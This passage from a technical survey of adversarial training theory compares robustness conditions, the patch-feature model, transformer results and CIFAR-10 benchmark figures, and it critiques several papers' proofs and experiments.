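The attack acts like extra noise of variance τ in every direction, so a coordinate with a weak signal loses the advantage of having little noise. For example, let μ = (3, 0.5), with noise variance 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. Then ρ = 1.58 gives τ = 1.

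| | Standard weights (3, 50) | Robust weights (1.5, 0.495) |
|---|---|---|
| Error without an attack | about 3 in a billion | 0.08% |
| Error at ρ = 1.58 | almost 100% | 6.7% |

The second coordinate is a non-robust feature in much the same sense as in the patch model, because it is very reliable without perturbation but becomes unreliable when perturbed by 0.5.

Kumano uses this calculation to study in-context learning in linear transformers, whose attention has no softmax. The model receives N labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, which it has to classify without changing its weights. Every task consists of two Gaussian clusters with the same μ and Σ, rotated at random. The attacker perturbs only the unlabelled input, and the budget condition is ρ = ε√d < ‖μ‖₂.

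Each layer of the transformer multiplies by a matrix that it estimates from the examples, so L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, Σ²μ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. The robust weights are a combination of r such terms, where r is the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that carry signal, so the theorem requires L ≥ r. After adversarial training on T tasks, the robust test error on a new task exceeds the best possible value by at most order 1/√T + 1/N. Standard training reaches the same optimum if r = 1, but if r ≥ 2 its robust error stays a fixed distance above the optimum, even with unlimited data.

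This is convergence in the sense of low robust test error, measured relative to the best possible error, which is close to 1/2 when ρ is close to ‖μ‖₂. The main theorem also describes weights that minimise the adversarial loss but does not show that gradient descent finds them. Kumano proves convergence of gradient flow only for two layers and r ≤ 2, with a single weight matrix trained.

*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, by Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), identifies a case in which standard training can find all the features and robustness can be added afterwards. The task is regression, and the target depends on the input only through its components along k hidden directions, where k is much smaller than the input dimension d. The main assumption is that these components and the target are independent of the rest of the input.

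Averaging any predictor's output over the irrelevant part of the input gives a new predictor that depends only on the hidden directions and whose worst-case squared error is no larger than the original's. A Euclidean attacker who moves the input in irrelevant directions uses up budget without changing the new predictor's output. So one can learn the hidden directions by standard training, freeze them, and then fit the network's second layer to perturbed inputs. The number of additional examples the second phase needs doesn't depend on d.

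The budget ρ can be any constant as d grows. Even a constant budget allows a strong attack, because a perturbation of length 1 along a hidden direction changes the input's component in that direction by 1, which is one standard deviation for standard Gaussian inputs. The theorem needs no upper limit on ρ like ‖μ‖₂, because it only guarantees an error close to the best possible one, which may itself be large. It assumes an exact minimiser for the second layer, and Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave computing it to future work.

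Their appendix shows that the result fails for l-infinity attacks. If the target is u·x for a unit vector u, the best robust weights for small budgets have the form u − c·sign(u), where c grows with the budget. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 0.1, the weights become (0.7, 0.5), which no longer point along u. Every weight shrinks by the same amount, as it did for the two clusters, because the largest change an l-infinity attack can make to the output is proportional to the l1 norm of the weights. The result that a model can learn features first and add robustness later therefore applies to l2 attacks, not to the l-infinity attacks usually used in experiments.

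### Attention under attack

Vision transformers cut an image into patches, called tokens, and use attention to decide how much weight each token gets. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simplified one with a softmax. One of the M tokens holds the signal, which is μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class. These two vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖₂. The remaining tokens hold noise, and the attacker can move every token by a Euclidean distance of ρ. There are three ranges of budgets:

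- *Up to order ‖μ‖₂/log d_h,* where d_h is the width of the attention layer, training goes much as it does without an attack. The network learns to attend to the signal token.
- *Above that order, up to order ‖μ‖₂,* the attack cancels the updates to the attention weights. All tokens keep a weight of about 1/M and the transformer behaves like a linear model. Training takes about M times as long and needs a stronger signal or more data.
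- *From ‖μ‖₂ upwards,* every classifier has a robust test error of at least 0.25.

In the first two ranges, the worst-case training loss falls below a chosen target and the robust test error is exponentially small. The logarithm probably comes from the softmax, which exponentiates its inputs. If these inputs are of order log d_h, a relative change of 1/log d_h shifts them by a constant amount, enough to change the attention weights by a constant factor.

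Zhang and colleagues also call this benign overfitting, but their data have no wrong labels. Their transformer theorem requires N·‖μ‖₂²/(σ²d), where N is the number of training inputs, to be at least of constant order, while Wang and colleagues' theorem for noisy clusters requires the same ratio to be small. The two conditions are compatible because the noise has to outweigh the signal only when there are wrong labels to fit.

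Since μ₊ and μ₋ are √2·‖μ‖₂ apart, an attacker with ρ ≥ 0.71‖μ‖₂ can move the signal token of either class to the midpoint between them. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 1/2, so an upper limit of "order ‖μ‖₂" on the attack budget has to mean a multiple below 0.71.

The second range has a tighter limit, for a familiar reason. If all tokens have equal weight, the network adds up M tokens of which only one holds a signal, but the attacker can push all of them. The best linear network of this kind survives only if

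ρ < ‖μ‖₂/(√2·M).

Zhang and colleagues' Lemma 5.5 includes a factor of M in the effect of the attack, but the next lemma omits it. Their theorem treats M as a constant, so a small enough constant in the budget condition repairs the argument. The repaired condition is restrictive at ordinary sizes. With 16 tokens, the limit is 0.044‖μ‖₂, and ‖μ‖₂/log d_h is below that only if d_h exceeds six billion.

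### The conditions on one scale

A signal on a single axis ought to suit an l-infinity defender, and for the ideal classifier it does. With a signal of length 5, that classifier tolerates ε up to 5. The averaged weights from the benign-overfitting example are a different matter. They contain the same signal, plus leftover noise of about 0.1 in each of 10,000 coordinates:

- Their Euclidean length is about 11.2, so they tolerate ρ up to 25/11.2 ≈ 2.2.
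- Their l1 norm is about 805, of which the signal accounts for 5, so they tolerate ε up to 25/805 ≈ 0.031.

The noise in the weights reduces the tolerable budget by roughly half for Euclidean attacks and by more than 99% for l-infinity attacks. The remaining l-infinity budget is little better than the 0.022 guaranteed by converting the Euclidean one, so the concentrated signal hardly helps. Training against an l-infinity attack could help a great deal, because it directly penalises the l1 norm of the weights. Moving every weight towards zero by 0.5 would remove nearly all of the noise and leave 4.5 of the signal.

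The last column of the table gives the l-infinity budget that each condition implies for a signal of strength 5 with d = 10,000. The calculations use 1 for unspecified constants and, where needed, n = 100, d_h = 128 and 16 patches. Because the data models differ, the numbers show orders of magnitude, not a ranking of the methods.

| Setting | Norm and budget condition | What the proof establishes | Example ε |
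|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clusters, best linear classifier | l-infinity, ε below the largest coordinate of μ | Exact robust error, no training | 0.05 (spread) to 5 (one axis) |
| Wide lazy networks, any training set | Any norm, perturbation sets of opposite classes don't overlap | Falling loss under the training attack | about 2.3, training inputs only |
| Separable data with margin γ | Euclidean, ρ < γ | Low robust test error if linear; a weaker version for leaky ReLU | 0.05 |
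| Noisy clusters, two-layer networks | Euclidean, ρ ≤ ‖μ‖₂²√(n/d)/C | Robustness on the training set; robust test error near the share of wrong labels | 0.025 |
| Vision transformer with working attention | Euclidean per token, ρ up to order ‖μ‖₂/log d_h | Falling worst-case loss and low robust test error | 0.01 |
| Linear transformer, Gaussian tasks | Euclidean, ε√d < ‖μ‖₂ | Robust test error near the best possible, for loss minimisers | 0.05 |
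| Multi-index regression | Euclidean, any constant ρ (here 1) | Worst-case squared error near the best possible | 0.01 |
| Patch data, Li and Li | l-infinity, α ≫ ε > β | Growth of the robust feature; the robustness claims have gaps | 0.29 for a sum over patches, 2.5 for any classifier |
| Patch data, Lee and Chung | l-infinity, ε below a small fraction of α | Low robust test error if every input is learnable | a small fraction of 5 |
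| Sparse coding, Allen-Zhu and Li | l-infinity, ε ≤ 1/(k^1.75·‖M‖_∞·d^c₀) | Low robust test error | 0.016, for k = 100 and features on axes |

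## What simulations and image experiments show

Li and Li tested their theory with a simulation on patch data and with networks trained on real images. In both, adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features much as the growth equations predict. However, the simulation uses a perturbation budget at which no classifier can be robust to every perturbation, and the best networks for CIFAR-10 still misclassify more than a quarter of attacked test images.

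### The switch near epoch 150

Li and Li simulated the running example from the growth equations, which has one patch with α = 2, 15 patches with β = 1, and ε = 1.2. They used two classes and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of a patch's 100 coordinates. They trained for 1,000 epochs with 100 training inputs and 100 filters per class, and recorded the largest A and the largest B in each class.

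Under standard training, B dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network mainly learned the non-robust features for about the first 150 epochs, when it classified unperturbed test inputs perfectly but had a robust test accuracy of zero. Then the growth of B slowed, and both A and the robust accuracy began to rise.

I find this fairly good evidence for the growth equations. They come from an asymptotic argument that assumes α is much larger than β, but the predicted order of events still appears here, where α is only twice β and the two growth rates without an attack, 8 and 15, differ by less than a factor of two.

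### Robust accuracy where no classifier is robust

The rise in robust accuracy is harder to interpret. Since ε is above α/2, every classifier has a robust test error of at least one half.

For this network, the true figure should be much worse. Suppose one filter in each class has A = 3, and ignore everything else. The attacker lowers the robust feature from 2 to 0.8 and adds 1.2 of the rival class's robust feature to all 16 patches. After the activation function, the true class scores about 1.7 and the rival class about 47. So a network that has switched completely to robust features still fails on essentially every input.

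Li and Li measured robust accuracy with what they call the standard PGD attack, but did not give its loss or step size. The usual version increases the cross-entropy in fixed-size steps and should find this perturbation. Noise weakly activates the rival's filter in about half of the patches, which gives the attack a gradient to follow, and eight patches would be enough to give the rival a score of about 23. The rising curve therefore suggests that the test attack mostly lowered the true class's score, as the training attack does. Under such an attack, a filter along u keeps a response of 0.8A and the network still classifies correctly.

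On this reading, the curve confirms that the network stopped relying on v, but it is not evidence for Theorem 4.4's claim about all perturbations.

### Robust and non-robust versions of images

Nobody can set all the non-robust features of a photograph to zero, so Li and Li approximated this with a method from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They used two reference networks, one from standard training and one from adversarial training. For each image X, they searched for an image X̂ that minimises ‖G(X̂) − G(X)‖₂, where G(X) is a reference network's internal representation of X. The images found with the standard network form the non-robust dataset, and those found with the adversarially trained network form the robust dataset.

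They then ran both kinds of training on the original images and tested the resulting networks on the two reconstructed datasets. For MNIST they used a ResNet-18 and a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) they used the larger WideResNet-34-10 and a budget of 8/255. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Unperturbed images | Attacked images | Non-robust versions | Robust versions |
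|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.56 | 0.04 | 88.11 | 44.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41 | 94.43 | 39.49 | 69.19 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 95.74 | 0.00 | 91.79 | 61.26 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28 | 45.13 | 10.88 | 67.88 |
| SVHN, standard | 96.84 | 0.16 | 73.91 | 65.38 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99 | 58.55 | 35.50 | 77.04 |

Adversarial training changes accuracy in the direction the theory predicts in every case, but the losses on non-robust versions are larger than the gains on robust versions. On CIFAR-10, it lowers accuracy on the non-robust versions by 81 percentage points, almost to the 10% expected from guessing, and raises accuracy on the robust versions by less than 7 points. The loss is 49 points and the gain 25 on MNIST, and the loss is 38 points and the gain 12 on SVHN.

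In the patch model, standard training leaves A close to its random starting value. The standard-trained image networks, however, already classify 45–65% of the robust versions correctly, so they have learned much that survives adversarial training. This looks more like feature purification than a switch from one feature to another. Allen-Zhu and Li's cosine measurements in AlexNet and ResNet also support feature purification.

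The construction is also somewhat circular. The non-robust versions contain whatever patterns produce the right representation in a standard-trained network, so other standard-trained networks should do well on them. The last two columns therefore partly measure which reference network the new network resembles. They don't measure the strength of any feature or how many patches carry it, so they can't establish whether 8/255 lies between β and α.

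### Attacks through each kind of feature

Li and Li's second image experiment uses the same representations to construct attacks. To get a cat image X classified as a dog, the attacker picks a random dog image X′ and searches, within the budget, for a perturbation Δ that brings G(X + Δ) as close as possible to G(X′). This counts as an attack through non-robust features when G comes from the standard reference network, and through robust features when G comes from the adversarially trained one. The attacked networks are different from the reference networks, so the perturbation has to transfer.

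The table gives success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over five random seeds.

| Network and attack | Cat → dog | Dog → cat | Car → plane | Plane → car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, through non-robust features | 71.41 | 80.36 | 54.08 | 76.74 |
| Standard, through robust features | 11.30 | 9.58 | 1.24 | 2.63 |
| Adversarial, through non-robust features | 9.60 | 15.16 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
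| Adversarial, through robust features | 19.38 | 26.00 | 2.64 | 1.96 |

The discussion of these results contains a mistake, which remains in the published version. It gives 9.60%, 15.16%, 0.34% and 0.40% as the success rates of robust-feature attacks on the standard network, but these are the rates for non-robust-feature attacks on the adversarially trained network. The correct rates are also low, so the conclusion that adversarial examples for standard networks come mainly from non-robust features still holds.

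In the last row, attacks on the adversarially trained network work better through robust features than through non-robust ones, as expected if the network relies on robust features. But if the feature strength α were much larger than the attack budget ε, attacks through robust features would hardly ever succeed. That is roughly true for cars and planes, but for cats and dogs these attacks succeed on a fifth to a quarter of images. The network presumably misclassifies some of those images even without an attack, though Li and Li don't report how many. Still, the ratio of α to ε probably varies a lot between pairs of classes.

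### Distances between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, which Li and Li cite to support their small perturbation budget, measured the smallest l-infinity distance between two training images with different labels. The distance was about 0.74 for MNIST, 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for SVHN. Each is more than twice the budget Li and Li used for that dataset (0.3, 0.031 and 0.031), so some function classifies every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation.

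These distances are weaker evidence about new images than they seem. The smallest distance between classes in a sample can only shrink as the sample grows, so it overestimates the true distance between the classes. The noisy Gaussian clusters in the previous section were an extreme case of this overestimation.

The measured distances are also weak evidence about α and β, because two photographs can differ by 0.21 in a single background pixel unrelated to their classes.

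### Images that stop looking like their class

Asking people to label attacked images is a more direct test of whether a perturbation stays inside a class. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) did this for the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images that its best network misclassified under attack. Participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and every participant's accuracy dropped by at least 21%. Using answers from people and the language model GPT-4, the paper classified 727 of the attacked images as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fits.

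If that judgement is right, a classifier that agrees with people can't score much above 92.7% on these attacked images. The paper's own estimate of human accuracy, 90.46%, generously assumes that people would classify all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. An attack designed to confuse people instead of a network could presumably lower human accuracy further.

This is compatible with a distance of 0.21 between the nearest images of different classes, because a blurry 32-by-32-pixel image of a cat may be far from every dog in the dataset and still stop looking like a cat after a change of 0.03. But this also means that some images are close enough to the boundary between classes for an allowed perturbation to carry them across it, which never happens in the patch model when ε is well below α/2.

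*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) assumes, unlike separated-class models, that the two class densities cross at a boundary. Without an attack, the best classifier predicts whichever class is likelier at each point. The paper compares this classifier with the one that minimises the robust error over all possible classifiers. Within any bounded region, the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart if the first classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth. The result holds for any norm, with a suitable definition of "smooth".

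Making a classifier robust need not move its decision boundary far, even though the robust error can't be zero when inputs lie right beside the boundary. The theorem assumes an exact minimiser and doesn't involve a network or gradient descent. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, but it needs at least about ε^(−Cd) samples in d dimensions, with C between 1.5 and 3. Even in ten dimensions, that is 10²⁰ samples for C = 2 and ε = 0.1.

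### Are non-robust features real?

The patch model also assumes that non-robust features are properties of the data. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers perturb each image until a trained network misclassifies it, then label it with the wrong class the network chose. Every label looks wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images classifies ordinary test images correctly much of the time. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) cites accuracies of 92% on MNIST, 77% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

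The natural explanation is that the perturbations contain faint but genuine features of the wrong class. Kumano and colleagues give a proof for very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, with a one-step attack of fixed Euclidean length. They show that each perturbation is parallel, up to a bounded remainder, to a weighted sum of the training inputs,

r_n ∥ (1/N)·Σ_k c_{nk}·y_k·x_k + remainder,

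where y_k = ±1 is the label and the weights c_{nk} are not negative. A single perturbation can therefore carry information about the whole training set. A network trained on enough such perturbations makes the same predictions as one trained on the original data, at least for inputs far from the decision boundary.

This theorem holds for any data distribution, which I think weakens the case for a separate non-robust feature. If the data contain only a robust feature, so that x_k = y_k·αu plus noise, the sum points roughly along u, and each perturbation contains a faint copy of u with the sign of the wrong label. A network could learn to classify from those faint copies even though no feature v exists. Success in the experiment therefore shows that perturbations carry class information, but not whether it comes from a second, weaker feature or from faint copies of the robust one.

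Other experiments challenge this interpretation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and networks trained on them learn nothing about the true classes. So at least some adversarial examples don't depend on features of the data. Ang Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are useful in supervised learning but of little use in self-supervised learning, and concluded that they are more like shortcuts for one kind of training.

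The milder reading is enough for the patch theorems, which only need a pattern that predicts the label and that the attacker can erase, even if it is useless for other purposes. The assumption that every class has its own features may be the more serious mismatch. Wei, Guo and Wang argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that features shared by several classes are typically useful for robust classification. Wheels, which cars and trucks share, would be an example. Li and Li's data exclude such features by construction.

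### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255, and also records the lower accuracy if a stronger attack reduces it further. The table shows a few of its entries, in per cent.

| Network | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
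| The same network with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Original PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Five-layer network trained for certification (2020) | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.64 |
| Standard training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The highest accuracy that has held up under stronger attacks is thus 73.71%. MeanSparse, an extra operation that filters small variations out of a network's features, seems to do better under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, still ranks MeanSparse first because it uses the AutoAttack figures. The average AutoAttack accuracy of these networks is 53.44%. The newest of them date from 2024, so an unlisted network may do better.

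These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy because they were measured by attacks. For the five-layer network in the table, a verifier certified 32.24% of test images, so the true figure lies between that and AutoAttack's 32.64%. The 73.71% figure has no comparable certificate. Research on certified training continues, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but its seven-layer networks are far smaller than the record holder.

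In the theorems, robust test error tends to zero, but the best network's error is at least 26.29%, or 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. The network gets 632 test images wrong without any attack, so the attack alone causes the other 1,997 errors. People examined these same images in the label study. Excluding the 727 invalid images leaves 1,902 errors on images that still look like their class.

A shortage of training data, in the patch model's sense, is an unlikely explanation. By the earlier rough estimate, the number of inputs per class should be well above the dimension, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and this network trained on about 30 million synthetic images per class. The quality of those images may matter more. In the study that produced the network, extrapolating the results to perfect synthetic data gave a predicted limit close to the study's estimate of 90.46% for people.

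Theorem 4.4 also implies that adversarial training costs nothing on unperturbed inputs, since no perturbation is one of the allowed perturbations. On real images it does cost something. Bunzel compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 networks with the accuracy that standard training gives for the same or a similar architecture, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. For the 41 networks with an exact match, the average loss was 7.9 points. (The reference figures come from other training recipes, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the attack.)

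### Budgets that differ by class

If feature strength varies between classes, a single budget may suit some classes but not others. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, analyse class-specific budgets, mainly as a way to handle datasets in which some classes are rare.

The theory uses two Gaussian clusters and a linear classifier with nonnegative weights. Some coordinates are strong, with a large mean μ₁, and the rest are weak, with a small mean μ₂. If the training budget for a class lies between μ₂ and μ₁, each training step raises or maintains the weights on the strong coordinates and lowers or maintains those on the weak ones. This condition is the linear counterpart of requiring ε to lie between β and α.

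Class frequency then determines where each budget should fall in that range. Suppose a single feature has means +4 and −4 and noise of standard deviation 1, and the positive class is ten times as common.

1. With a budget of 1 for both classes, the attacked means are +3 and −3.
2. Errors on the common class count ten times as much in total, so training moves the decision threshold from 0 to about −0.38, which favours the common class.
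3. Raising the rare class's budget to 1.90 moves its attacked mean to −2.10. Near the middle, the rare class now has as many attacked inputs as the common one, and the best threshold is 0 again.

If the common class has K times as many inputs as the rare class, the attacked means of the common class (m₊) and the rare class (m₋) must satisfy m₋² = m₊² − 2σ²·log K. The extra budget for the rare class therefore depends on the imbalance, the noise and the strength of the features.

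The practical method, RobustLT, keeps only the first of these. It raises each class's budget in proportion to √(log K), where K is now the size of the largest class divided by the size of that class, and keeps the average budget over the training data at the usual value. For a version of CIFAR-10 whose class sizes fall exponentially by a factor of 50, a moderate setting (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) gives a budget of 5.6/255 for the most common class and about 12.9/255 for the rarest.

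Zhang and colleagues tested every class at the usual 8/255 with 20-step PGD. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a tenfold imbalance, adding RobustLT to ordinary adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the rarest 80% of classes from 13.3% to 16.3%. Adding it to a method that already corrects for class frequency raised that accuracy from 18.8% to 23.3%. Stronger settings eventually reduced robust accuracy. They attribute this drop to budgets above the theoretical limit μ₁, but they don't measure μ₁ for any image class.

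RobustLT also increases the budget gradually from zero during the first part of training. This helps up to a point, but a very long ramp improves accuracy on unperturbed images and hurts robustness. The patch equations suggest this may be because a weak early attack lets the non-robust feature grow early in training.

Setting budgets by feature strength would require a way to measure that strength in real images. Budgets set by frequency alone would be the same for cats and cars in the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10, even though the targeted attacks turned cats into dogs far more easily than cars into planes. For linear classifiers, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025) relates how robust and useful each direction in the data is to how a defender should spread protection, but the directions are known in advance.
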